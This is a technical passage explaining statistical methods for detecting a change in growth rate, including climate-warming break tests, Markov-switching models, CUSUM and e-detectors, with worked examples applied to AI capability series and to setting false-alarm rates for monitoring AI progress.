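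Most of that result comes from year-to-year noise, the short period after the possible break and the search for its date. The largest t-statistic was at 2012, where the slope rose from 0.019 to 0.029 °C a year. The difference of 0.010 had a standard error of 0.0065, giving t = 1.53. Even with a date fixed beforehand, t would have had to exceed 2.01. To find the right cut-off for a search, Beaulieu and colleagues simulated 100,000 steadily warming series with the estimated noise and took the largest t-statistic from each, which gave a 5% cut-off of 3.11. To reach that cut-off, warming after 2012 would have had to be about 0.039 °C a year, double the earlier rate.

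They tested for a change in either direction because they thought a one-sided test was unjustified so soon after a debate about a pause in warming. They also found that the 2023 temperature was above the 99th percentile of the old trend's predictions, which is striking but is little evidence about the slope.

Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, ran the same test with 2024 included and again found no significant change in the raw data. They then removed the estimated effects of El Niño (a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific), volcanic eruptions and variations in the sun's output. In all five adjusted records, the test found a break in 2013 or 2014 with more than 99% confidence.

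Their adjustment starts from the model

temperature = smooth trend + a·volcanoes + b·El Niño + c·sun + noise,

where each of the three factors acts with a delay that they estimate from the data. They smooth the temperatures over about 20 years, explain the remaining fluctuations with the three factors, subtract the explained part, and repeat the process until the results settle. Scientists measure the three factors separately from global temperature, so the method doesn't simply delete whatever departs from a straight line.

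The two results differ because the second analysis had less noise. With the same estimated slope change, raising t from 1.53 to the cut-off of 3.11 would have required halving the standard error. The adjustment also changed the slope. For HadCRUT, the later rate is 0.34 °C a decade in the adjusted data and 0.29 in the raw data, which end a year earlier. The 2026 result does not overturn the 2024 result, because the 2024 result did not show that warming had continued at a steady pace.

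Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the methods generally sound but points out that the tests ignore the uncertainty in the adjustment that produced the cleaner series. They treat the adjusted temperatures as measurements, even though the strengths and delays of all three factors are estimates. The true standard errors are therefore larger than the reported ones. A simulation could include this uncertainty by repeating the whole adjustment on every artificial series before testing it. Foster and Rahmstorf acknowledge that some of El Niño's effect on 2023 and 2024 may remain in the adjusted data. Without those two years, only two of the five records still reach 95% confidence.

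Climate scientists disagree more about the size of the change than about its existence. In Tandon (2026), *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study*, Zeke Hausfather calls removing El Niño "more of an art than a science" and doubts that the underlying rate is 0.35 °C a decade instead of the 0.27 that he and others had estimated. In Foster and Rahmstorf's results, the rate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The bent line gives a current rate of 0.34 to 0.42 °C a decade, while a quadratic, which also rejects steady warming, gives 0.25 to 0.29. Beaulieu found the agreement between the five records reassuring but told Tandon that the acceleration might be temporary. Her co-author Robert Lund was still less sure of an acceleration when Live Science reported on the result in *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*, and the climatologist Michael Mann sees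 no evidence for one in the past ten years.

Other measurements make chance a less likely explanation. The Science Media Centre published an expert comment on the 2024 paper, which noted that satellite and ocean measurements fluctuate less from year to year and already showed the Earth heating faster. Together with the adjusted temperatures, these measurements make some acceleration probable, though a near-doubling is much less certain.

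The start date also affects this dispute. Both groups tested for a recent change in series beginning in 1970, after a plateau that began around 1940. Foster and Rahmstorf attribute the clear acceleration found in analyses of 1960 to 2020 mainly to that plateau. That result is correct for those years but does not show that warming sped up after 2010.

Adjusting an AI series in a similar way would require a source of noise that can be measured separately and is not part of the growth being tested. Differences between repeated runs of the same model qualify, as do known differences in how evaluators set up a benchmark. Training compute does not qualify, because its growth is one of the causes of rising capability. Subtracting its effect could remove a real acceleration or create one that was not in the original series.

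## Markov-switching models of slow and fast growth

The broken-line model assumes that the growth rate changes once and then keeps its new value. A Markov-switching model lets growth move between a few typical rates, called regimes, such as slow and fast. The regime can't be observed directly, so the model's main output is the probability that growth is currently fast, which is updated with each new reading. Stephen Goldfeld and Richard Quandt introduced such models in 1973. Hamilton's *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (1989) made them popular by applying them to recessions in the United States.

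### Growth from hidden regimes

In its simplest form the model is

yₜ = m(sₜ) + eₜ,

where yₜ is the rise of the series in quarter t, sₜ is the regime in that quarter, m(sₜ) is the regime's average growth, and eₜ is independent noise with standard deviation σ. Because the model describes rises instead of levels, the series is a random walk whose drift switches between two values.

A Markov chain governs the switching, which means that the chance of each regime next quarter depends only on the regime now. These chances are the transition probabilities. If a regime has a probability p of continuing for another quarter, it lasts exactly k quarters with probability pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p), and its expected duration is

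1/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a regime lasts 20 quarters, or five years, on average. The chance that it ends next quarter is 5%, however long it has lasted.

### From a reading to a probability

Suppose slow growth averages 2 points a quarter and fast growth 4, which matches the earlier example of 8 and 16 points a year. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.5, both regimes have a staying probability of 0.95, and the probability that growth is already fast is 0.05. The next reading is 4.5. The calculation, known as Hamilton's filter, has three steps:

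1. Predict. Growth can be fast this quarter because it stayed fast or because it switched, so the probability before seeing the reading is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095.
2. Weigh by likelihood. The height of each regime's bell curve at 4.5 is proportional to exp(−(4.5 − m)²/(2σ²)), which is 0.946 for fast growth and 0.249 for slow. Multiplying by the predicted probabilities gives 0.095 × 0.946 = 0.090 and 0.905 × 0.249 = 0.226.
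3. Normalise. Dividing by the sum makes the two probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of fast growth is 0.090/0.316 = 0.28.

This result is the starting probability for the next quarter. If the next two readings are also 4.5, the probability rises to 0.63 and then 0.86.

Steps 2 and 3 multiply the odds of fast growth by e^x, where

x = (m_fast − m_slow)·(y − midpoint)/σ²

and the midpoint is the average of the two means, here 3. A reading of 4.5 gives x = 1.33, so it multiplies the odds by 3.8. A reading of 3 leaves them unchanged.

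The noise has a large effect because σ is squared. If each measured level has an error of 3 points, the difference between two levels has an error of about 4.2. With σ = 4.2, the same three readings raise the probability of fast growth only to 0.23. Measurement error also breaks the assumption of independent noise, because a lucky score raises measured growth in one quarter and lowers it in the next. A more elaborate version of the model treats the true level as unobserved and estimates it separately from the measurement error, but it has more unknowns.

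A jump in level can also look temporarily like a change of regime. If a jump as large as the 4.7-point gap between Epoch AI's two ECI lines occurred in one quarter of otherwise slow growth, the reading would be 6.7, and the probability of fast growth would rise from 0.05 to 0.74. Two ordinary readings of 2 would then lower it to 0.51 and 0.30. An analyst who saw the 0.74 would probably report an acceleration, even though the growth rate had not changed.

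### Probabilities at the time and in hindsight

The filtered probability for a quarter uses only the readings up to that quarter. The smoothed probability also uses later ones. To calculate it, the analyst starts with the last quarter and works backwards. For the second quarter of the example, the calculation is

0.626 × (0.95 × 0.858/0.614 + 0.05 × 0.142/0.386) = 0.84.

The first factor is the filtered probability. In the brackets, 0.858 and 0.142 are the final probabilities of fast and slow growth in the third quarter, and 0.614 and 0.386 are the probabilities predicted before that quarter's reading came in. Fast growth in the third quarter turned out to be more likely than predicted, which also raises the probability of fast growth in the second quarter.

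| Probability of fast growth | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, before the reading | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Filtered, with readings so far | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Smoothed, with all three readings | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The smoothed probabilities, which use the full sample, make fast growth look likely from the quarter of the first high reading. With only the data available at the time, an analyst would have put the probability at 0.28. For the quarter before that, the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.37 once later data are included. Smoothed probabilities are the better estimate of when growth changed, but they can't be used to measure how quickly the model detected the change.

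Filtered probabilities can also contain hindsight. A program usually estimates the regimes' means and staying probabilities from the whole series, including quarters after the one being classified, and it may use figures that include later revisions. A fair test of detection speed has to re-estimate the model for each quarter using only the data available then. For the ECI, that requires saved copies of old editions.

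### Recessions in US output

Hamilton applied his model to quarterly growth in US gross national product (GNP) from the early 1950s to 1984. He also allowed growth to depend on its deviations in the previous four quarters. Boldin (1996), in *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach*, lists the original estimates, from which the expected durations follow:

| Regime | Growth per quarter | Staying probability | Expected duration |
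|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | −0.36% | 0.755 | 4.1 quarters |
| Expansion | +1.16% | 0.905 | 10.5 quarters |

Hamilton concluded that shifts between positive and negative growth are a recurrent feature of the US business cycle, and that a typical recession permanently lowers the level of GNP by about 3%. He suggested that the model could be used to define recessions objectively.

The estimates were fragile. When Boldin fitted the same model to revised data for the same years, he found Hamilton's solution again, but also two others that fit better. In the best-fitting one, output fell by about 2% in the low-growth regime, which never lasted more than one quarter and so captured isolated bad quarters rather than recessions. When he extended the data to 1986, he no longer found Hamilton's solution.

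The likelihood (how probable the data are under the model) can have several peaks, and the fitting program climbs from a starting guess to the nearest one. Boldin therefore recommends trying many starting guesses. He also warns about models in which the noise differs between regimes, because the likelihood grows without limit if one regime contains a single observation and its noise shrinks towards zero. In a short AI series, one exceptional release could become a "regime" this way, so it is safer to give both regimes the same noise level, σ.

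A simpler version of the model has done better in practice. *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) drops the dependence on earlier quarters and fits the model to growth in gross domestic product (GDP). The fit uses no official recession dates, but its estimates of average growth and of the probability of staying in each state are close to those the dates imply. Hamilton and Marcelle Chauvet reconstructed the recession probabilities the model would have produced with the data available in each past quarter, and since 2005 Hamilton has published new ones without later revising them. Both sets closely track the official recession dates. Each is a smoothed probability, calculated after one more quarter of data arrives, so the delay is known. This record supports using the method on a series that has gone through many recessions, which is much easier than using it on a series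 with one possible change.

### Why one regime against two is hard to test

The filter assumes that there are two regimes, so it calculates a probability of fast growth even for a series with only one. Whether the second regime exists needs a separate test. The natural choice is the likelihood ratio statistic, which is twice the difference between the log likelihoods of the two fitted models. In ordinary problems it follows a chi-squared distribution when the simpler model is true. Here it does not, for several reasons:

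- If there is only one regime, the transition probabilities have no effect on the data, so every value fits equally well. The unknown break date causes the same trouble in Andrews' test.
- At the one-regime solution, the likelihood can be flat in the direction of a second regime. Its slope there is zero whatever the data are, and the standard theory needs that slope to vary with the data.
- A transition probability may lie at 0 or 1, the edge of its possible range.
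- The likelihood can have several peaks, and the highest may be far from the one-regime solution.

Ignoring these problems produces too many false alarms. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour (2024), in *MSTest*, a guide to their software for these tests, give an example in which both the mean and the noise may switch. Their simulated 5% cut-off is 9.2, whereas the chi-squared table gives 6.0 if only the second mean and second σ count as extra coefficients. The simulation used only 99 artificial series, so 9.2 is approximate. The Bayesian information criterion has the same problem, because its justification depends on the same conditions.

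Hansen dealt with the problem in *The Likelihood Ratio Test under Nonstandard Conditions* (1992) by calculating a standardized likelihood ratio over a grid of values for the second regime and the transition probabilities. He then derived an upper bound on how large the maximum would be by chance. Because the test relies on a bound, it is cautious and can miss real regimes. Hansen applied it to US output and could not reject a single-regime model in favour of Hamilton's. He found strong evidence for a different switching model, in which the regime is drawn independently each quarter and one of the coefficients on past growth also switches.

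Garcia (1995), in *Asymptotic Null Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio Test in Markov Switching Models*, simplified the search by varying only the transition probabilities and excluding 0 and 1. His cut-offs are also considerably higher than the chi-squared ones. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour leave his test out of their software partly because they doubt that his derivation's assumptions about the flat likelihood hold for these models.

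Marine Carrasco, Liang Hu and Werner Ploberger published a test in 2014 that needs only the one-regime fit. For a switch in average growth, it looks at the residuals eₜ of that fit and builds its statistic from

eₜ² − σ² + 2·Σρᵗ⁻ˢ·eₜ·eₛ,

where the sum runs over all earlier quarters s and ρ is the assumed persistence of the regimes. The products are positive when neighbouring residuals have the same sign, as they do when growth stays fast or slow for several quarters. The analyst tries a range of values for ρ, keeps the largest statistic, and finds its p-value by simulating series with one regime.

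Serial correlation also gives neighbouring residuals the same sign, so the one-regime model has to include it. Regime switching and serial correlation are hard to tell apart. In the example with staying probabilities of 0.95, regimes alone produce a correlation of 0.28 between growth in neighbouring quarters. A one-regime model with correlated noise can reproduce this correlation and those at longer lags exactly, so only finer features of the data, such as readings that cluster around two values, can distinguish the two models.

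Small differences between regimes are very hard to detect. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2018) prove in *Testing the Number of Regimes in Markov Regime Switching Models* that with normally distributed noise, the smallest detectable difference can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/8), where n is the number of observations. Halving it would then take 256 times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary coefficient. They also prove that simulated cut-offs are valid in large samples.

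Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour offer a basic simulation test and a stricter one for short series. The basic test works like Hansen's bootstrap, but it generates the artificial series from the fitted one-regime model and compares likelihood ratios. The stricter test repeats this for other plausible one-regime models and keeps the highest p-value. If it covers every possible one-regime model, its false-positive rate stays at or below the nominal level in a series of any length.

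They applied the tests to US output over three periods, with these p-values:

| What may switch | Test | 1951–1984 | 1951–2010 | 1951–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth | Hansen | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Average growth | Carrasco, Hu and Ploberger | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Average growth | Simulated likelihood ratio | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Growth and noise | Hansen | 1.00 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
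| Growth and noise | Carrasco, Hu and Ploberger | 0.19 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Growth and noise | Simulated likelihood ratio | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

None of the tests finds a second regime in roughly the period that Hamilton studied, even with more than 130 quarters of data. All of them find one in the longer periods if the variance of the noise can also switch. But US output began to fluctuate much less in the mid-1980s, so the second regime may reflect steadier growth rather than faster growth. Someone testing for a changed growth rate should therefore check which parameter differs between the regimes.

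### A change that never reverses

Unlike a recession, an acceleration in AI might be permanent. In *Regime-Switching Models*, Hamilton (2005) represents a permanent shift by setting the probability of staying in the new regime to 1. He considers a probability below 1 more natural for many economic changes, because a government can reverse a change in policy.

Siddhartha Chib's 1998 changepoint model extends the one-way case to several changes. The series starts in regime 1, and each quarter it either stays in its current regime or moves to the next. Once it reaches the last regime, it stays there permanently. Only the filter's prediction step changes. With two regimes, slow growth followed by fast growth, and a staying probability of 0.95 for slow growth, the predicted probability of fast growth is its current probability plus 5% of the current probability of slow growth.

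The next table compares the two models on four readings of 4.5 followed by three of 1.5. The two values are equally far from the midpoint.

| Filtered probability of fast growth | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring regimes | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| One-way change | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The recurring and one-way models give nearly the same results while growth is high. When growth falls back, under the recurring model the drop is mostly evidence that a fast period has ended. The one-way model doesn't allow a return to slow growth, so low readings can only count as evidence that the change never happened. If a real acceleration lasted a year and then stopped, the one-way model could not describe it correctly.

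The models also make different forecasts. If growth is known to be fast now, the one-way model predicts 4 points a quarter indefinitely, while the recurring model predicts that growth will drift back towards the long-run average of 3, reaching about 3.4 after two years. An analyst who chooses recurring regimes has therefore assumed, before looking at any evidence, that the acceleration will probably fade.

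Chib's model does not predict the growth rate after the next change either. In 2006, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann proposed a remedy, which Hamilton describes in his survey. They assume that future changes resemble past ones in size and spacing, and estimate both from the series' history, which must include several changes.

### AI series with one possible change

Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour list applications of Markov-switching models in macroeconomics, finance, climate, energy and health, but none to a series of AI or technological progress. Economists have also used regimes to describe slow and fast productivity growth. The model suits an AI series less well than most of these applications, mainly because the series is so short.

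The ECI, for example, has about nine quarters of data before Epoch AI's estimated break and seven after it. If the dates are right, the slow regime ended once, after nine quarters, so the best estimate of its expected duration is nine quarters, with a 95% interval from less than three quarters to almost 90 years. The fast regime had not ended when the data did, so its estimated probability of continuing each quarter is 1 and its estimated expected duration is infinite. But seven quarters without an exit are also compatible with a 35% chance of leaving the regime each quarter.

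The average growth rates are less uncertain. With quarterly noise of 1.5 points, averages of nine and seven readings have standard errors of 0.5 and 0.6 points. A difference of 2 points between them therefore has a t-statistic of about 2.6, before correcting for the search for the date of the change. Fitting two lines gives much the same information, so the regime model adds little to the estimate of the slope change. The model also estimates transition probabilities, but the data contain almost no information about them.

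The growth rate of a third, faster regime cannot be estimated before that regime has produced any observations. If growth doubled again, to 8 points a quarter, the two-regime filter would put the probability of fast growth close to 1 and keep it there, with no sign of a further change. The change would show only in the model's poor fit to the new readings. A reading of 8 is 2.7 standard deviations above the fast regime's average, and two readings that high in a row would occur by chance about once in 70,000 pairs of quarters. Anyone using the filter should therefore check how probable each new reading was under the whole model, as well as which regime is more likely. An analyst can add a third regime with an assumed growth rate, but the timing of its alarms will then depend on that assumption.

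The data also need to be evenly spaced in time. Quarterly growth in a frontier series is zero when no model sets a record, while daily interpolation makes growth constant between records. An estimate of σ from interpolated values will be far too low, and the filter may then indicate a new regime at almost every record.

With so little history, it is more honest to state a chosen staying probability and show how much the result depends on it. In the example, after one reading of 4.5, the probability of fast growth is 0.19 if both staying probabilities are 0.99, but 0.53 if they are 0.80. After three such readings, it is 0.78 and 0.89, respectively.

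## Monitoring a series as new data arrive

An analyst who follows AI progress may want to check after every release whether growth has changed, as Anthropic does for its own growth rate in its safety assessments. False alarms accumulate with repeated testing, so monitoring needs different methods and a different way of counting errors than a single test does.

### Why a 5% test does not stay at 5%

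Medical statisticians met this problem early, because doctors want to stop a trial as soon as the result is clear. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes a two-page note that quantified it. If researchers test the accumulating data ten times at the 5% level, they get a false positive in nearly 20% of trials of a useless treatment. To keep the overall rate at 5%, each of the ten tests must use a p-value threshold of 1.07%. An analyst who tests a series after each of five releases a year runs ten tests in two years, though the false-positive rate rises less at first if the analyst starts with a long history of data.

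McPherson's correction requires a planned number of tests, but analysts tracking AI progress don't plan to stop after a set number of releases. Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996) point out in *Monitoring Structural Change* that economists' tests for a finished series are unsuitable for open-ended use, because an analyst who repeats such a test forever will, with probability one, eventually find a break that doesn't exist. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. The sum of n independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, divided by √n, has the same typical size at every n, but its highest peaks grow like √(2·ln ln n). This growth is very slow but has no upper limit, so the peaks eventually pass 1.96 and every other fixed cut-off.

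Any method that reacts as quickly to a change in year 30 as to one in year 1 will eventually raise a false alarm, because it responds to a few quarters of unusual data and, given enough time, chance will produce them. Its false-positive rate over an unlimited period is therefore 100%, however good the method is. Statisticians instead use the average time to a false alarm, G, also called the average run length. False alarms come at roughly random times, so the chance of at least one within T years is about 1 − e^(−T/G). If G is 25 years, that chance is 18% in the first five years and 63% in the first 25.

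### Page's running total

The oldest monitoring method, Walter Shewhart's control chart, tests each reading separately. In the earlier example, growth may rise from 2 to 4 points a quarter, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5. An alarm at any reading above 5.5 gives a G of 100 quarters. But even after growth has risen to 4, only 16% of readings exceed 5.5, so the average wait for an alarm is more than six quarters.

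E. S. Page's cumulative sum method (CUSUM), published in 1954, also uses the earlier readings. It has four steps:

1. Choose the old growth rate, the new rate worth detecting, and the noise level. Here they are 2, 4 and 1.5.
2. For each new reading y, calculate the evidence Z = (4 − 2)·(y − 3)/1.5² = 0.89·(y − 3). This is the same quantity that Hamilton's filter uses to update the odds of fast growth. It is positive when y is above the midpoint, 3, and negative when y is below it.
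3. Add Z to the running total W. If the result is negative, set W to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when W reaches a threshold.

In the next example, the growth rate changes after quarter 4 and the threshold is 3.0.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, y | 1.2 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Evidence, Z | −1.60 | 0.36 | −0.44 | −1.87 | 1.60 | 0.53 | −0.27 | 1.87 |
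| Total, W | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 1.60 | 2.13 | 1.87 | 3.73 |

The alarm comes in quarter 8, the fourth quarter of faster growth. The most likely date of the change is the last quarter in which W was zero, here quarter 4.

Resetting the total to zero is essential. While growth is slow, Z averages −0.89, so without resets the total would reach about −36 after ten years. It would then take another ten years of fast growth to bring the total back to zero.

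Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate the trade-off between delay and false alarms with a simulated series. Its average rises after reading 500 by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, which is too little to see on a chart. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the change 60 readings after it occurred, but lowering the threshold to 1 caused a false alarm at reading 112.

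### The price of fewer false alarms

In Lorden (1971), *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, the mathematician Gary Lorden worked out how short the delay can be for a given G. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain, he measured the delay in the worst case, which means the change date and the earlier readings that make detection slowest. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that begins when W is zero. The smallest achievable worst-case delay is then about

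ln(G)/I,

where I is the average evidence per reading after the change. For normally distributed noise,

I = (new rate − old rate)²/(2σ²).

The formula depends on how high the threshold must be and how fast the total climbs after a change. If growth never changes, a sum of Z started at one fixed date, without the floor at zero, has at most an e^(−a) chance of ever reaching a. CUSUM in effect starts such a sum at every reading and raises an alarm when any of them reaches the threshold a. Lorden proved that the average time to a false alarm is then at least e^a readings, so a threshold of ln G is high enough to make that average at least G. After a change, the total climbs by I per reading on average, so it needs about ln(G)/I readings to reach the threshold. Lorden also proved that no other method can do substantially better when G is large. George Moustakides showed in 1986 that CUSUM, with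 its threshold tuned to give exactly G, has the shortest possible worst-case delay for every G.

In the example, I = 4/4.5 = 0.89. The delay is about five quarters if one false alarm is allowed every 25 years (100 quarters), and about three and a half if one is allowed every five years. The formula is an approximation for large G, and 20 or 100 quarters is not very large, so the next table compares it with a direct calculation of CUSUM's average delay.

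| Average time to a false alarm | Tuned threshold | Delay from ln(G)/I | Delay calculated directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.5 | 3.4 quarters | 2.5 quarters |
| 25 years | 3.0 | 5.2 quarters | 4.0 quarters |
| 125 years | 4.6 | 7.0 quarters | 5.8 quarters |

The formula overstates the delay by about a quarter but is nearly right about the trade-off between delay and false alarms. Making false alarms five times rarer adds one and a half to two quarters of delay, whatever the initial false-alarm rate. Using ln G as the threshold keeps false alarms rarer than the target requires, but it delays detection more than necessary. For a G of 100 quarters, ln G is 4.6, and the actual average time to a false alarm at that threshold is over 500 quarters.

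These delays are calculated as if the analyst knew the old growth rate. An estimate from nine quarters of data has a standard error of 0.5. If the old rate was really 2.5 and the analyst entered 2, the average time to a false alarm falls from 25 years to about seven. An error in the new growth rate matters less. If growth rises only to 3, CUSUM with a threshold of 3.0 still detects the change, but after almost three years instead of one. Lorden also analysed a version for an unknown new rate, which tries every rate above some minimum and keeps the largest total. Its threshold has to be somewhat higher, but for large G the delay is still close to ln(G)/I, with I calculated for the true new rate.

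The formula also assumes that growth readings are independent. If they are serially correlated, false alarms come more often than G implies. A series that fluctuates around a fixed trend line needs a different formula, because the gap between the old and new trend lines widens over time after the growth rate changes.

### Boundaries that limit false alarms for good

Chu and colleagues kept the aim of an ordinary test, a false-positive rate of 5%, and made it hold however long the monitoring lasts. The analyst adds up the differences between the new growth readings and the growth expected from the history, divides the sum by σ, and reports a break when the result leaves a pair of widening curves. With m quarters of history and n quarters of monitoring, one suitable pair is

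±√((m + n)·(6.0 + ln((m + n)/m))).

The logarithm makes the curves widen slightly faster than the random swings of the sum, so if the growth rate doesn't change, the sum has a 95% chance of never crossing them.

However, this method is slower to detect changes that happen long after monitoring begins, because the sum contains all the noise since then and the curves have widened to allow for it. In the example, with 16 quarters of history and the old growth rate known, a change at the start of monitoring takes about ten quarters to push the sum across the curve, while a change ten years later takes about eighteen. Chu and colleagues likewise found in simulations that detection time depends on when the break occurs, as well as on its size and the noise.

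Leisch, Hornik and Kuan (2000) reduced this problem by comparing the history with estimates from a moving window of recent data, so that old readings drop out. In their simulations, this method compared favourably with one of the original procedures when the change came late. But some extra delay is unavoidable for any method that limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm. Such a method has to divide the permitted 5% chance among infinitely many possible change dates, so late dates get very small shares and require stronger evidence.

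### Keeping a probability for every possible start date

In Adams and MacKay (2007), *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, the question is how long the current growth rate has lasted. The algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length, the number of readings since the last change. It updates them with each new reading:

1. For each run length, calculate how probable the new reading is, given only the data since that run began.
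2. Multiply each run's probability by the result, and by 1 − H for the chance that the run continues.
3. Collect the remaining share, H, from all the runs and give it to a new run of length zero.
4. Divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

H is the hazard rate, the assumed chance of a change at any reading. If changes come at random, on average once every λ readings, H is 1/λ. Adams and MacKay used a λ of 250 for rock measurements from a well and for daily share returns, and of 1,000 weeks for coal-mining disasters between 1851 and 1962. The mining example is close to a growth-rate problem because the rate of disasters is the slope of their cumulative number.

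With a constant hazard, the probability that a new run has just begun equals H regardless of the data. The algorithm can therefore detect a change only from later readings, and the assumed hazard strongly affects how soon it does. Suppose growth has averaged 2 points for 16 quarters, with noise of 1.5, and the algorithm starts with a probability of 1 that the underlying rate was steady throughout. Its prior for a new growth rate is a normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. After four readings of 4.5, the probability that growth has changed rises to 68% if the hazard implies an average of 20 quarters between changes, but only to 27% if it implies 100. Analysts should therefore report results for several hazards, as they should for several staying probabilities in a Markov-switching model.

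Unlike the two-regime filter, the method gives each new run its own growth rate, so it can recognise a third, faster rate that has never occurred before. It assumes that readings within a run are independent and that the new rate is unrelated to the old one. It also has no built-in limit on false alarms, so an analyst who acts whenever the probability passes 90% has to find G by simulating series without a change.

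### E-detectors

The thresholds described so far depend on a model of the noise, such as a bell curve with a known standard deviation. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops a method with weaker assumptions. The method is anytime-valid, meaning that its guarantees hold even when the analyst uses the data to decide when to stop.

An e-detector works like a series of bets against the claim that growth is unchanged. At every reading it places a new bet of 1 unit, at odds that are fair or unfavourable if the claim is true, and adds up the current holdings from all the bets. If growth has not changed, each bet is worth at most 1 unit on average when the analyst stops, whatever the stopping rule, so the average total at that point can't exceed the average number of readings. An analyst who stops when the total reaches G must therefore wait at least G readings on average for a false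 alarm.

This guarantee is exact for every G, so it doesn't depend on having a long series. The readings need not be independent or follow a known distribution, but the analyst must still define what counts as no change. In the usual construction, no change means that expected growth at each reading, given everything that came before, is at or below the old rate. This condition can fail if fast quarters tend to follow fast quarters, and then the guarantee no longer holds. In general, only the average time to a false alarm is guaranteed. Shin and colleagues prove limits on the detection delay only for certain kinds of noise.

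If the noise is normally distributed, each reading multiplies the gambler's holding by e^Z, and the total M becomes e^Z·(M + 1). Over the eight quarters in the CUSUM table, M reaches 79, below a threshold of 100. If growth in quarter 9 is 4.4, M rises to 279 and triggers the alarm, one quarter later than the tuned CUSUM.

Another version uses the largest single holding instead of the sum, as CUSUM does. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the analyst can't tune the threshold, because the sum is at least as large as the largest holding, so it never raises an alarm later at the same threshold. If the new growth rate is unknown, the analyst can run detectors for several rates and average them, which keeps the guarantee. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the number of detectors needed depends on the threshold and on the gap between old and new behaviour.

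Shin and colleagues tested the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They looked for a rise in the average score difference from below −1 to above 1. They assumed only that no game would end with a difference of more than 80 points, and they set G at 1,000 games, which is more than ten regular seasons. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

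The method can also limit the chance of ever giving a false alarm, if the stakes shrink over time and total at most 1 unit. The delay then grows with the logarithm of the change date. In the growth example, with a 5% limit and a stake of 1/(k(k + 1)) at reading k, the delay is about four quarters for a change at the start and about twelve quarters for a change ten years later.

### Choosing a method and a false-alarm rate

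For five releases a year, Page's CUSUM is the best choice. So few readings can't support a method that has to learn the noise or the new growth rate from the data, and the two growth rates of interest are easy to state beforehand. CUSUM can also handle uneven gaps between releases. In the example, growth of 8 or 16 points a year with permanent shocks of 3 points a year gives each release the evidence

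Z = 8·(R − 12t)/9,

where R is the rise since the last reading in points and t is the time since then in years. The analyst should set the threshold by simulating steady series with realistic release dates, several degrees of serial correlation and an uncertain old growth rate. If there will be only one review at each of the next ten releases, McPherson's 1.07% is a simpler alternative, provided that the p-value for each look already allows for the search over break dates.

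Weekly data, such as a company's use of computing power, suit an e-detector that averages over several possible new growth rates. Two hundred weeks of data are enough to estimate the correlation between neighbouring readings fairly well, so the analyst can apply the detector to the errors of a forecast that allows for it. If G is 25 years, the threshold is 1,300 weeks. However, weekly data do not shorten the delay if the shocks are permanent, because more frequent readings add no evidence about the growth rate.

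The choice of G depends on the consequences of an alarm, which statistics can't decide. Suppose a false alarm costs F, each quarter of undetected fast growth costs D, and the chance of a change in any quarter is p. The average cost per quarter is then roughly F/G + p·D·ln(G)/I, which is lowest at

G = F·I/(p·D).

If a false alarm does as much harm as two quarters of delay and changes come once in five years, the best G in the example is about 36 quarters, or nine years. If a false alarm does only as much harm as half a quarter of delay, the best G is little more than two years. The formula is crude at such short intervals, but it shows how much the best G depends on the harm from a false alarm relative to the harm from delay.

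An AI company that must pause work after an alarm has reason to prefer a large G, while its critics have reason to prefer a small one. The body that must act on the alarm, such as a regulator or a board with outside members, should therefore set G after hearing from those whom a false alarm would harm and those whom a late one would harm. It should publish G and the planned response before the next release.

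## How long a real change takes to confirm

A test can confirm a slope change only after the new growth rate has moved the series far enough from its old path. How long that takes depends on the noise, the number of models, the size of the change and the length of the history before it.

### Independent errors and a known date

Suppose a series has m evenly spaced models a year and independent errors with a standard deviation of s. The growth rate changes by d at a date the analyst fixed beforehand, with L years of data before it and D years after it. The delay follows in four steps:

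1. Take the bent term of the broken line, max(0, t − τ), and remove the best-fitting straight line from it. The squares of what remains add up to m·L³D³/(3·(L + D)³).
2. The variance of the estimated slope change is s² divided by that sum. Since (L + D)/(L·D) = 1/L + 1/D, the standard error is s·√(3/m)·(1/L + 1/D)^1.5.
3. To give a 5% test 80% power, the true change must be 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 reach the cut-off, and another 0.84 put 80% of the estimates above it.
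4. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for D gives the delay:

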